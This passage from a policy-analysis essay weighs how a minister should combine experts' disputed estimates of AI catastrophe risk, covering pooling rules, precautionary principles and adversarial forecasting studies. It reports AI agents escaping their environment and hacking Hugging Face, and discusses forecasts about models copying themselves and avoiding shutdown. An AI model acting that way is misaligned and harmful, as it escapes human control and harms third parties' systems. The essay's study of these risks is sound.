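Easwaran and colleagues count the loss of independence as another fault of averaging. Suppose both advisers think that two safeguards would fail independently, but the skeptic gives each a 1 percent chance of failing and the concerned adviser gives each 50 percent. The average for each safeguard is 25.5 percent. If the safeguards failed independently at that rate, both would fail 6.5 percent of the time, but averaging the advisers' probabilities of a double failure gives 12.5 percent. The higher figure seems better for the minister, because if the first safeguard fails, the concerned adviser was probably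 right, and the second is then much more likely to fail too.

Linear pooling can also be defended on grounds of accuracy. Forecasts are often scored by their squared distance from the truth, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If catastrophe happens, a minister who picked an adviser at random would have an average error of 0.780, compared with 0.765 for one who used the average. If it doesn't happen, the errors are 0.031 and 0.016. Averaging beats picking at random whenever the advisers disagree, and Elkin and Pettigrew prove that no other rule can guarantee this. But the guarantee depends on the scoring method. With a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the geometric mean of odds has a larger guaranteed advantage than the linear average.

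Experiments give some support to the geometric mean. Ville Satopää and colleagues compared pooling methods on 69 geopolitical questions answered by about 1,300 forecasters, and the geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the average probability. It was more accurate still when they extremized it, which means pushing the result further from 50 percent to correct for forecasters who were too cautious. Those results concern ordinary events whose outcomes soon became known, so they don't show how to pool estimates of an unprecedented disaster. Extremizing would be justified only if AI experts were also known to be too cautious.

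Averaging the advisers' figures is a convenient rule of thumb, but an ideal reasoner who would trust either adviser alone would not use it. Suppose the minister would accept either adviser's figure after hearing only that adviser, and the average after hearing both. To be consistent, the minister must expect that, whatever figure one adviser gives, the other's will on average be the same. This can hold for both advisers only if they never disagree.

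### Weights, outliers and medians

In the example, linear pooling favors the precaution unless the minister is almost sure that the skeptic is right. Giving the concerned adviser a weight of 8 percent brings the average above 2 percent, whereas the geometric mean requires a weight of 52 percent. A minister who gives the concerned adviser a weight of 60 percent would get 15 percent from linear pooling and 3.2 percent from the geometric mean, and should adopt the precaution under both. So evidence about which camp deserves slightly more trust could change the decision, even if it is too weak to justify deferring to that camp.

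The two rules are vulnerable to different kinds of extreme answer. If 49 experts say 0.1 percent and one is certain of catastrophe, the linear average is 2.1 percent, so one person has raised it above the threshold for taking the precaution. The geometric mean gives extreme skeptics similar power. If the skeptical adviser lowered their estimate from one in a thousand to one in a billion, the linear average would barely move, from 12.55 to 12.5 percent, but the geometric mean would fall from 1.8 percent to about 0.002 percent. If the skeptical adviser answered exactly zero, the geometric mean would also be zero, unless the concerned adviser were certain of catastrophe.

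Nobody's record could show that they can tell a one-in-a-thousand risk of AI catastrophe from a one-in-a-billion risk. This weakens the objection, open to defenders of the geometric mean, that linear pooling would throw away an excellent reason the skeptic may have for saying one in a billion. The objection is much stronger when the skeptic is an engineer who has tested a bridge. A question's format might also change people's answers about extinction nearly a millionfold, as one earlier study found. If a change of format cut the skeptic's odds by a factor of a million, the geometric mean of the two advisers' odds would fall by a factor of a thousand. When an adviser who might well be right says 25 percent, the minister should not abandon a cheap precaution because of how another adviser expresses a very small probability.

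Surveys usually report medians, which a few extreme answers barely affect but which can hide the views of a large minority. If 60 experts say 0.1 percent and 40 say 25 percent, the median is 0.1 percent and the mean is about 10. If the 40 all raised their estimates to 90 percent, the median would still be 0.1. The median can also jump when only one expert changes their mind. With 51 experts at 0.1 percent and 50 at 25, one expert switching from the lower estimate to the higher would move the median from 0.1 to 25 percent, while the mean would rise by a quarter of a percentage point. A minister who wants to compare a survey with the 2 percent threshold therefore needs the individual answers, or at least the mean.

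Asking more experts helps less if they tend to make the same errors. If the correlation between any two experts' errors is 0.5, an average of 100 experts is only about as reliable as an average of two independent ones. A large panel drawn from one camp can therefore produce a stable number that is still wrong. The minister would do better to give weight to each distinct line of reasoning than to each person who repeats it.

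### Whether the spread matters more than the mean

Some analysts think the mean is misleading however carefully the minister calculates it, and that the distribution of possible risks matters more. They point out that an AI catastrophe would require several things to happen. For example, companies would have to build very powerful systems, the systems would have to pursue harmful goals, and people would have to fail to stop them. One unlikely step is enough to make the whole sequence unlikely. If people are uncertain how likely each step is, many combinations of plausible probabilities give a low overall risk and only a few give a high one, so the actual risk is probably well below the mean.

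A simple model supports this. Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps, and the true probability of each, given the steps before it, is equally likely to be 90 or 30 percent. The mean risk of catastrophe is 0.6 to the sixth power, or 4.7 percent. But the true risk has a 66 percent chance of being below 2 percent, and only a 1 in 64 chance of being at its maximum of 53 percent.

This doesn't mean the minister should reject the precaution. In about two-thirds of cases it would cost more than it saved, but the loss would never exceed the precaution's cost of 1 unit. In the worst case it would save almost 27 units, and across all cases it saves an average of 2.3. The risk is probably low, but that is no better a reason to reject the precaution than to cancel fairly priced fire insurance.

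The model also assumes that the uncertainties are independent. If one background assumption determined the probabilities of all six steps, so that they were either all 90 percent or all 30 percent, the mean risk would be 27 percent instead of 4.7. The camps' disagreement seems to be at least partly of this kind, since someone who expects AI systems to be hard to control is likely to give high probabilities for several steps. The claim that the risk is probably low is therefore less secure than the six-step calculation suggests.

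The distribution does matter if the minister can learn more before deciding. A minister who trusts the two original advisers equally should adopt the precaution. Suppose research could first reveal which adviser was right. Half the time it would show that the skeptic was right, and the minister would save the 1 unit that the precaution costs while giving up only 0.05 units of protection. The research would therefore be worth up to 0.5 × 0.95, or about 0.48 units. If both advisers had said 12.55 percent, learning which one to trust would be worth nothing.

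But when the minister must make a single choice now and goes by expected value, only the pooled probability matters. If she trusts two advisers equally and they say 0.1 and 25 percent, the precaution saves 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 12.5 = 6.3 units on average. It saves the same amount if both advisers say 12.55 percent, although most people would feel far less sure of themselves when the advisers disagree.

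A minister who wants to preserve the disagreement can keep both estimates as a set instead of pooling them into one number. Elkin and Pettigrew find that, of the approaches they consider, only this one has every property on their list, including all those in the table. But one adviser with an absurdly extreme opinion can widen the set until it is almost useless. Here, one estimate is below the 2 percent threshold and the other is far above it, so the minister needs a further rule to decide. Elkin has connected this approach to a version of the precautionary principle for policymakers who have to act while scientists disagree.

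## The case for precaution

A minister who keeps both estimates, 0.1 percent and 25 percent, still has to decide whether to pay for the precaution. Defenders of precaution say she can decide without knowing which adviser is right. They argue that if a harm would be grave and nobody can rule it out, she should guard against it now, while the experts still disagree. This is the idea behind the precautionary principle, but people use that name for several rules, some much more demanding than others.

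### Three versions of the principle

Governments agreed at a 1992 United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. This version of the precautionary principle rules out only one reason for inaction. A minister may still reject a licensing requirement because it costs too much, but not because nobody has proved the danger.

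The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts the Rio Declaration with a statement that about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote at the Wingspread conference in 1998. They held that when an activity threatens health or the environment, precautionary measures "should be taken" even before scientists have fully established cause and effect. Under this version, the threat obliges the minister to act despite the uncertainty.

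The Wingspread group also wanted the burden of proof to fall on whoever proposes the activity. An AI company would have to show that its next model was safe enough to train, whereas today a government usually has to show that it isn't. The government can choose the standard of proof, so the rule needn't require companies to prove absolute safety, which critics say is impossible. The rule's main practical advantage is that it gives companies a reason to look for problems. Safety tests can only hurt a company that is allowed to go ahead until someone proves its model dangerous.

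Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to liberal principles to put the burden on those who want restrictions, but some philosophers defend precaution on liberal grounds too. A liberal state may restrict people's freedom to stop them from harming others, and the worse the harm, the less probable it has to be. On this view, a government may act against a severe and scientifically plausible harm even if nobody can estimate its probability. AI companies would also be imposing the risk on billions of people who never agreed to it.

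All three versions require a threat that deserves to be taken seriously, and expert disagreement can help show that a threat does. Suppose some competent researchers who have studied the question put the risk at 25 percent, and skeptics who have studied it just as long can't show them where they went wrong. The minister then has evidence that existing knowledge doesn't rule out a catastrophe, but not that one is likely, because the skeptics' opinion counts against that as much as the other researchers' opinion counts for it.

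Almost every imaginable disaster has people who believe in it, so a worried group isn't enough to justify precaution. The philosopher Hopster notes that scholars of the precautionary principle disagree about a great deal but all seem to require a realistic possibility of harm. David Resnik, whose version of the principle the encyclopedia describes, judges this by asking, for example, whether a threat fits with what scientists already know and whether it has precedents. OpenAI's agents broke out of their intended environment in July 2026, which set a precedent for AI systems acting outside human control, though not for AI systems killing people.

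The minister might instead decide to act on any risk above some minimum probability, but she can't apply that threshold with confidence if she can't say with confidence which side of it a risk falls on. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) makes this point about whether AI systems might be able to suffer, and it applies here too. If the minister sets her threshold at 1 percent, one of her advisers will tell her that the risk from AI is far above it and the other that it is far below.

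### When the worst case should decide

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, without using probabilities. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. With option A, you either get $100 or get shot, and with option B, you get either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each outcome is, you should surely choose B.

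As a general rule, though, maximin is far too cautious. Someone following it would turn down a gamble that pays 15 or 5 in favor of one that pays 7 or 6. Gardiner therefore limits it to cases that meet four conditions, which he develops from John Rawls.

| Gardiner's condition | Does the AI dispute meet it? |
|---|---|
| Nobody can estimate the probabilities, or the estimates are extremely insecure | Mostly, since estimates for the same event differ more than a hundredfold |
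| The decision-maker cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees | Doubtful, since AI could bring large gains in medicine and science |
| The other options could have unacceptable outcomes | Yes, if the outcomes include human extinction |
| The threats are realistic | The concerned camp thinks so, and many skeptics don't |

The second condition, that the cautious option must guarantee an outcome people could live with, is the hardest to meet. A precaution that only halves the damage of a catastrophe does not meet it.

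Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that Gardiner's conditions restrict the principle to easy cases. Almost any sensible rule will recommend a precaution that is sure to prevent a catastrophe and costs next to nothing. The restricted principle doesn't help with a precaution that is expensive or might not work, and both could be true of a license for AI companies. *There is no core to precaution* goes further and argues that no single decision rule or formula can capture what precaution is.

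Steel's version begins with the Rio Declaration's idea that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction in the face of a serious threat. The decision-maker then specifies how bad the harm must be, how much evidence of it there must be, and what precaution to take. These answers must be proportional to one another. For Steel, this means the rule must be consistent, so that it doesn't forbid the precaution it recommends. It must also be efficient, so that people choose the less costly of the precautions it can consistently recommend.

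Suppose the minister tries the rule "If an activity might cause a catastrophe, ban it." AI development might cause one, but so might a ban, perhaps by leaving the world without a drug that could have stopped a pandemic. The rule therefore forbids the ban too and fails the consistency test. She could instead ask for more evidence, with the rule "If there is credible scientific evidence that a kind of AI system could escape control and kill millions, its developers need a license." This rule is consistent as long as nobody has comparable evidence that licensing would kill millions. If outside testing would protect people just as well for less money, efficiency requires her to choose testing.

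This is a better guide than maximin because it applies the same standard of evidence to the dangers of regulation and the dangers of AI. But it doesn't determine how much protection is worthwhile, so the minister still needs to calculate that.

### Deciding with a range of probabilities

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever color wins the prize. No single probability can explain this, since anyone who thinks red is less than 50 percent likely in the second urn should think black is more than 50 percent likely there. This preference for known probabilities over unknown or disputed ones is called ambiguity aversion. A minister who shares it would pay more to avoid a risk disputed between 0.1 and 25 percent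 than to avoid one that everyone put at 12.55 percent.

Some decisions don't require her to take any view of the dispute. Sunstein recommends checking whether a measure would be worthwhile across the whole range of estimates. In our example, where the precaution halves a loss of 100 units, the expected saving ranges from 0.05 to 12.5 units. She should buy any such precaution that costs less than 0.05 units and refuse any that costs more than 12.5. The one on offer costs 1 unit, so she can't decide by this check alone.

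*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2025) lists several cautious rules for such cases. One is maxmin expected utility, which Stewart calls Γ-maximin. Under this rule, the minister calculates each option's expected loss at every probability in the range, then compares the options by their largest expected loss. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe, her expected loss is 100*p* without the precaution and 1 + 50*p* with it.

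| Option | Expected loss if the risk is 0.1% | Expected loss if the risk is 25% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No precaution | 0.1 | 25 | 11.5 |
| Precaution | 1.05 | 13.5 | 0.95 |

At worst she expects to lose 13.5 units with the precaution and 25 without it, so maxmin favors the precaution.

The Hurwicz rule also takes the best case into account. She gives a weight *w* to each option's worst expected loss and 1 − *w* to its best. The precaution then comes out ahead when

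13.5*w* + 1.05(1 − *w*) < 25*w* + 0.1(1 − *w*),

which is true whenever *w* is above about 7.6 percent. She has to be very optimistic indeed to refuse.

Under minimax regret, she chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much more she loses than she had to. She loses 0.95 units more than she had to if she takes the precaution and the skeptic is right, and 11.5 units more if she refuses it and the concerned adviser is right. Taking the precaution therefore minimizes her maximum regret.

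The three rules agree because the precaution requires only a small sacrifice. If it meant giving up 10 units, she would expect to lose at most 22.5 units in total with it and 25 without it, so maxmin would still favor it. But her maximum regret would be 9.95 units if she took it and only 2.5 if she refused it, so minimax regret would be against it. Maxmin supports giving up as much as 12.5 units for the precaution, and minimax regret only about 6.3.

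A minister who deferred to the concerned adviser would also pay up to 12.5 units, and one who averaged the two estimates with equal weights would also pay up to about 6.3. In a choice this simple, the Hurwicz rule gives the same answers as a weighted average. The philosopher Greg Bognar objects on similar grounds that Gardiner's principle is redundant, since a utilitarian who treats unknown probabilities as equal would reach the same decisions wherever it applies. Defenders of precaution reply that treating the probabilities as equal is itself an arbitrary guess, and that the weight in a rule like Hurwicz's expresses how much one cares about avoiding the worst, not who is probably right. Their position is coherent, but a minister who follows maxmin will act exactly as if the concerned camp's figure were correct, and she will need to defend that to taxpayers as a choice about values.

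She should also avoid confusing maxmin expected utility with plain maximin, which depends only on final outcomes. Sven Ove Hansson uses the example of a dying lake to illustrate the problem. Some scientists think iron acetate would save it, others think it will recover by itself, and others think it will die regardless. The death of the lake would be a loss of 12, and the acetate would do 5 units of harm to animals that drink the water. Maximin favors leaving the lake untreated, because the worst outcome is then a loss of 12, compared with 17 if the lake is treated and dies anyway. Minimax regret favors treatment, because using the acetate unnecessarily means a regret of 5, while failing to save a treatable lake means a regret of 7.

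Hansson thinks leaving the lake alone is the precautionary choice. The same reasoning would have odd results if applied to AI. Many safety measures make a catastrophe less likely without making it less severe. If the minister's precaution worked like that, its worst outcome would be a loss of 101 units, compared with 100 for doing nothing, so maximin would rule it out even if it made catastrophe a thousand times less likely.

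### The value of waiting

Regulators often respond to disagreement by asking for more research. Sunstein quotes U.S. federal guidance, in effect until 2023, that allowed agencies to consider deferring a decision while they gathered data but warned that delay has costs.

If the minister trusts both advisers equally, learning for certain which is right before she acts would save her only 0.475 units on average, because her only possible gain is skipping an unnecessary precaution. That is less than half the cost of the precaution, and it assumes that the answer is immediate and free.

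Waiting for research to settle the question would leave people unprotected in the meantime. If the danger is spread evenly over the 74 years until 2100, each year without the precaution adds a loss of about 0.084 units on average, and after five and a half years the total loss exceeds the value of the answer. If the concerned adviser instead expects half the danger in the next ten years, the loss exceeds that value after only a year and a half. If research has only a one-in-ten chance of settling the question, which may be optimistic after years of argument, these limits fall to about seven months and less than two months.

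The case for waiting is weaker still if she can undo the precaution. Economists have shown that when people expect to learn more later, reversible options are worth more than they seem, because they leave other choices open. Licensing is one such option, since a parliament can repeal it, whereas extinction is permanent. If the cost of 1 unit were spread evenly over the 74 years and repeal were free, waiting would gain her nothing. She could act now and end the precaution as soon as the skeptic proved right.

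Waiting makes more sense for expensive measures that are hard to undo. If the precaution cost 5 units, all of it paid at the start, knowing who was right would be worth almost 2.5 units. The minister could then reasonably wait for nearly eight years even if half the danger fell in the next ten, provided the research was sure to give her an answer.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyzes opinions about AI risk, records another argument that some skeptics make for delay. They think general intelligence will take major breakthroughs and may be centuries away, in which case nothing people do now is likely to help, and future generations will be better placed to act. This would be a good argument if the timeline were reliable, but most forecasters have recently underestimated how fast AI would improve.

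### Precautions with risks of their own

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the principle's strong form leads "in no direction at all," rather than to too much regulation. Both regulation and the lack of it create risks, so a principle that forbids every action that might do serious harm forbids everything, including doing nothing.

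To illustrate the objection, suppose the precaution might itself do a further 15 units of harm, for example by driving AI research to places with no safety rules, and nobody can say how likely this is. The worst expected loss with the precaution rises from 13.5 to 28.5 units, more than the 25 she could expect to lose without it. Under maxmin, she should now refuse the precaution. Minimax regret gives the same result, as does the Hurwicz rule at any weight, because the precaution is now worse in both the best case and the worst.

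So caution alone doesn't favor regulation, because the result depends on which dangers the minister counts, and lobbyists can always think of another.

Defenders of the principle reply that Sunstein attacks a version few people hold, since most formulations apply only to severe harms and require some evidence of them. Steel doesn't think a minimum standard of evidence is enough, because the dangers of a precaution might meet it too. His consistency requirement would then block the precaution, but the minister would not be paralyzed. She could look for another measure with fewer side effects, or for a stricter standard of evidence that only one of the two dangers meets.

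The result also depends on how ignorant she is. The 15-unit harm reverses maxmin's recommendation only because she can't rule out that the harm is certain. If she knew that its probability was at most 50 percent, it would add at most 7.5 units, and the precaution's worst expected loss would be 21. Maxmin would then favor the precaution again, as it would if she could set any upper limit below about 77 percent. People who study regulation could plausibly help her set such a limit, because governments have licensed many industries and can see what happened.

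History gives precaution some further support. Steel examined cases that critics had called excessive regulation and found that in many of them no government had regulated anything. Where one had, the rules were mostly limited and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. But delays in responding to real hazards often led to serious and lasting harm. Steel concludes that governments are biased toward delay when an influential group profits now and the harm is uncertain or distant. These conditions describe the AI industry well, though strict rules for AI might burden society much more than a warning label does.

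### Lost benefits and rival countries

Regulation can also do harm by preventing benefits. Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst case may also eliminate "miracles", meaning enormous benefits whose probability is just as uncertain. An AI system that could cure most cancers would be an example.

Suppose AI might bring a windfall of 40 units, nobody knows how likely this is, and the precaution would halve the windfall. This example ignores the 15 units of side effects. A minister who follows maxmin would still take the precaution, even if the windfall were worth 40 million units, because in her worst case there is no windfall to lose. Under minimax regret she would reject it, since she could regret taking the precaution by almost 21 units and not taking it by only 11.5. Under the Hurwicz rule, she would have to give the worst case about 65 percent of the weight to favour the precaution,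 up from 7.6 percent.

This is a serious fault in maxmin. A patient who dies because a regulation delayed a cure is no better off than one who dies of a regulation's side effects, and a rule that counts only the second death is hard to defend. Minimax regret is better in this respect, which is one reason the economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer it as a version of the precautionary principle.

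Defenders of precaution can reply that safety rules usually delay benefits, whereas extinction would end them for good. This argument is reasonable, but people who are ill now can't wait indefinitely. It is strongest for narrow rules. If only the few systems most likely to escape control need a license, companies can keep using other AI to look for drugs.

Governments that slow down may also lose ground to rivals that don't. The Pentagon is being cautious about this worst case. In its January 2026 AI strategy, it wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, *AI and the Future of National Security*, 2026). Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

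Rivals weaken the case for acting alone but don't eliminate it. Suppose other countries create four-fifths of the danger, so that the minister's precaution would save only 10 units in a catastrophe instead of 50. The probability of catastrophe at which the precaution becomes worth taking then rises from 2 percent to 10 percent. If she trusts her advisers equally, she should still take it, since she would give up 1 unit to save 1.26 on average, but not if she had to give up slightly more. If slowing down also helped a reckless rival take the lead, she would have to count that as a further harm, which could easily exceed 15 units. The objection is much weaker against measures that don't slow a country down, such as better security against theft, or that also bind rivals, as some proposals to pace AI development would.

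### Tiny probabilities and manufactured doubt

If the stakes are high enough, a very small probability can seem to justify almost anything. If extinction meant a loss of a million units instead of 100, a precaution that uses 1 unit and halves the loss would be worth taking whenever the risk exceeded one in 500,000. Committed supporters of a policy could claim that it has that much chance of preventing extinction, and opponents could claim that it has the same chance of causing it.

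The usual answer to this is to require a realistic possibility, which excludes invented dangers, though exactly where realistic possibilities begin is harder to say. But the case for precaution against AI doesn't rest on a tiny probability. The concerned adviser says 25 percent, and the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, assuming rapid progress, said 10 percent for a catastrophe by 2100. Critics can't dismiss these figures as too small to matter, so they have to argue that the figures are baseless, as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

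People can also manufacture disagreement, and the decision rule determines which side gains from it. If governments wait for experts to agree, a company can block regulation by paying a few experts to disagree. The Rio version removes most of the reward for doing this, because doubt no longer excuses delay. Maxmin removes all of it, since the minister's worst case would still be 25 percent even if she hired a hundred more skeptics who put the risk at exactly zero.

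But maxmin gives people a reason to manufacture alarm. One new adviser who says 90 percent would raise the most the minister should pay for the precaution from 12.5 units to 45, however many experts think that adviser is wrong. Some of the skeptics in *Why They Disagree* suspect that people can use fear of AI to control regulation. The minister can protect herself by asking who paid for each extreme estimate, high or low, and whether it rests on independent reasoning. But she is then judging which experts to trust again, rather than relying on caution alone.

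### How much risk security experts would accept

Precaution also requires a view about how much risk is too much. Between April and July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed 111 people who work on American national security, 87 percent of whom had served in the US government. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the institute asked them what risk of catastrophe would be tolerable in exchange for the economic and strategic advantages of leading in AI. Thirty-five percent set the limit below 1 percent. Twenty-six percent set it at 5 percent or higher, including 12 percent who would accept a risk of 20 percent or more. Another 24 percent were too uncertain to name a limit.

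Respondents also estimated the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. Sixty-one percent put this risk at or above their own limit, which was the finding that attracted attention.

The 61 percent figure covers only the 56 respondents who gave a definite answer to both questions, so it represents about 34 people, or three in ten of the full sample. Respondents chose ranges rather than exact numbers, and the figure combines the 45 percent who put the risk in a higher range than their threshold with the 16 percent who put both in the same range. The other 39 percent put the risk lower. Someone who thought the risk was 2 percent and would accept 4 could be among the 16 percent. It is therefore wrong to claim, as in a heading in the report's appendix, that most experts place the risk above their own threshold.

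Other accounts from the institute are less precise. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a press release, gives the 61 percent figure without saying that it covers only people who answered both questions. It also states that 33 percent of respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, but in the full report 33 percent is the median probability that respondents gave for this. In the institute's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Tkeshelashvili ties the threshold finding to humans losing control of AI, but the survey question covered any catastrophe that AI might cause.

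The institute recruited respondents through professional networks, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the survey. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably overrepresents people who already consider AI an important policy issue. But the survey closed on July 15, before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, so the same people might be more worried now.

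Even so, the answers show that people with similar jobs disagree about acceptable risk almost as much as AI researchers disagree about probability. Some would stop at a risk of less than 1 percent, while others would continue at 20 percent. People who gave high estimates of the risk did not always call for caution. When asked to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, 38 percent of respondents wanted a balance, 32 percent favored safety and 29 percent favored speed. The minister's two advisers could agree that the chance of catastrophe was 5 percent and still disagree about the license.

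## Why the disagreement has lasted

How the minister should respond to her advisers' disagreement depends partly on its cause. If they have never properly heard each other's arguments, she could bring them together and expect their estimates to converge. If they lack data, she could pay for tests of AI systems. But if they start from different assumptions about how the world works, neither a debate nor a few tests will narrow the disagreement much, and she should plan to decide while they still disagree.

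The game theorist Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people can't knowingly disagree if they have the same priors, meaning the probabilities they start with before seeing any evidence. The proof also assumes that each knows the other's current probability and knows that the other is rational, that each knows the other knows this, and so on. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls the assumption of identical priors problematic in practice. But the theorem still implies that if two experts know each other's estimates and disagree, they started with different priors, at least one of them has reasoned badly, or they don't trust each other's reasoning.

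### Eight weeks of argument

The most detailed evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, in which opponents worked together to find out why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, in which 22 people took part between April 1 and May 31, 2023. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent in the institute's 2022 tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The organizers expected them to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10 percent, and found some of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

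Participants debated on a private online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other camp. On these calls they summarized each other's views and looked for questions that might change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics had extra reading on AI risk, and most attended question sessions with specialists.

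By the end, the median skeptic's estimate had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 percent and the median concerned participant's had fallen from 25 to 20 percent. Little of even this slight convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another now thought humanity somewhat more likely to survive an AI takeover, an outcome the project counted as an existential catastrophe only if civilization also collapsed beyond recovery. Five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typo.

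Rosenberg and colleagues considered whether the camps misunderstood each other, expected different things in the short run, expected different things in the long run, or had different general outlooks. Misunderstanding seems the least likely explanation, because the two camps gave similar lists of the best arguments on both sides. The skeptical arguments on both lists included that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The arguments for concern included that AI is progressing fast, that nobody knows how to align it, and that competition makes companies careless.

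The camps were still far apart after all those hours, which is hard to explain by ignorance of the arguments. Some misunderstanding may have remained, since people can repeat an argument without grasping why others find it convincing, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. As Field suggested after the 2025 survey, ignorance may explain more of the disagreement in the wider field, so a debate might help the minister's less specialized advisers more than those who know the subject best.

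The 2022 tournament had a similar result. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion, although they had incentives to share their best arguments. Disagreements can also persist in other fields. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that beliefs had changed, 24 percent reported no change, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run new studies together, whereas the AI forecasters relied mostly on arguments.

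### Questions that might narrow the gap

Participants and organizers proposed about 250 ideas for questions whose answers might change people's estimates. They turned 33 into questions for ten-minute forecasts and studied four at greater length. Participants estimated how likely each event was and what they would think of the risk if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated how much each answer should be expected to narrow the gap.

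The best question for narrowing the gap between skeptics and concerned participants was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise effective ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". It narrowed the gap most for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, while no other question did so for more than seven.

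In one pair, called Blake and Yael in the study, Blake was a skeptic who put the risk at 0.2 percent, and Yael put it at 22.9 percent, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR found these abilities, Blake's estimate would hardly change and Yael's would rise to 30.5 percent, widening the gap to 30.3 points. If it didn't, Yael's would fall to 19.4 percent, narrowing the gap to 19.2 points. The geometric mean of their odds gives a 22 percent chance that METR will find the abilities, so the expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points.

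Answering the best question anyone found would therefore close only about 5 percent of the gap. The gap would narrow mainly if the answer were no, because years of progress without these abilities would reassure the concerned camp.

Skeptics would be inconsistent if they expected to change their minds much, because a person's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can give themselves at most a 10 percent chance of ever reaching 1 percent. Their estimates may still change a lot if something surprises them. The median skeptic gave METR only a 1 percent chance of finding the abilities, but would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1 percent, if it did.

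Some popular topics would not change the median estimate in either camp, including faster American economic growth before 2030 and a law requiring tests of AI systems. Participants also interpreted the same event in opposite ways. If the world economy grew by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2070, ten of the 22 would think catastrophe more likely, because AI would evidently be very powerful. Eight would think it less likely, some because people would evidently have kept such powerful AI under control.

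Each camp would learn most from changes of mind on its own side. The median concerned participant would lower their risk estimate to 6 percent if at least three of five named safety researchers said by 2030 that they had halved their own estimates. The median skeptic wouldn't change theirs in response. The most informative question for the skeptics was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5 percent or more by 2030. In Aumann's terms, the camps don't trust each other's reasoning, so learning the other side's opinion doesn't bring their estimates closer.

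Participants may be poor judges of what would change their minds. Concerned participants often expected new policies to make little difference, yet several lowered their estimates during the project because of politics. Their median estimate if AI caused two increasingly deadly incidents was 37 percent when they thought for ten minutes and 17 percent when they spent about an hour on the question.

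### What has happened since

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 doesn't settle the METR question. Agents that hack another company's computers have shown a dangerous ability, but they haven't necessarily shown that they can copy themselves or survive an attempt to shut them down.

The incident comes closer to settling another of the project's questions, whether a developer would try to disable or destroy its own AI system that cost at least $10 million to build, after the system showed "power-seeking behavior". Rosenberg and colleagues count autonomous hacking as such behavior, so the break-in probably qualifies. OpenAI paused some of its development afterward, but that may not count as disabling a system. If the answer is yes, the median concerned participant would raise their estimate to 30 percent and the median skeptic to 0.2 percent, leaving them further apart.

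One question was whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The median concerned participant thought this 10 percent likely, and the median skeptic 20 percent. The answer is very likely yes, since OpenAI announced in September 2026 that an AI had solved a Millennium Prize Problem. But participants had said that a yes would leave their estimates of AI risk at 20 percent for the concerned group and 0.12 percent for the skeptics, so by their own forecasts the result should hardly change their views.

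Two of the five safety researchers in the question about changing minds, Paul Christiano and Neel Nanda, gave public warnings in September 2026. Neither man's warning shows whether his estimate has risen or fallen since 2023, but it now seems less likely that three of the five will halve their estimates.

There is also little sign that experts in general had moved toward the concerned camp by the spring of 2026. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 12 percent. The institute's 2026 panel put it at 2 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. But the two panels had different members, and the 2026 panel answered before the break-in.

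Most of the project's questions will have answers by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to learn by then whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views about existential risk. A clear link would give the minister a better reason than she has now to trust one camp.

### Disagreement about when

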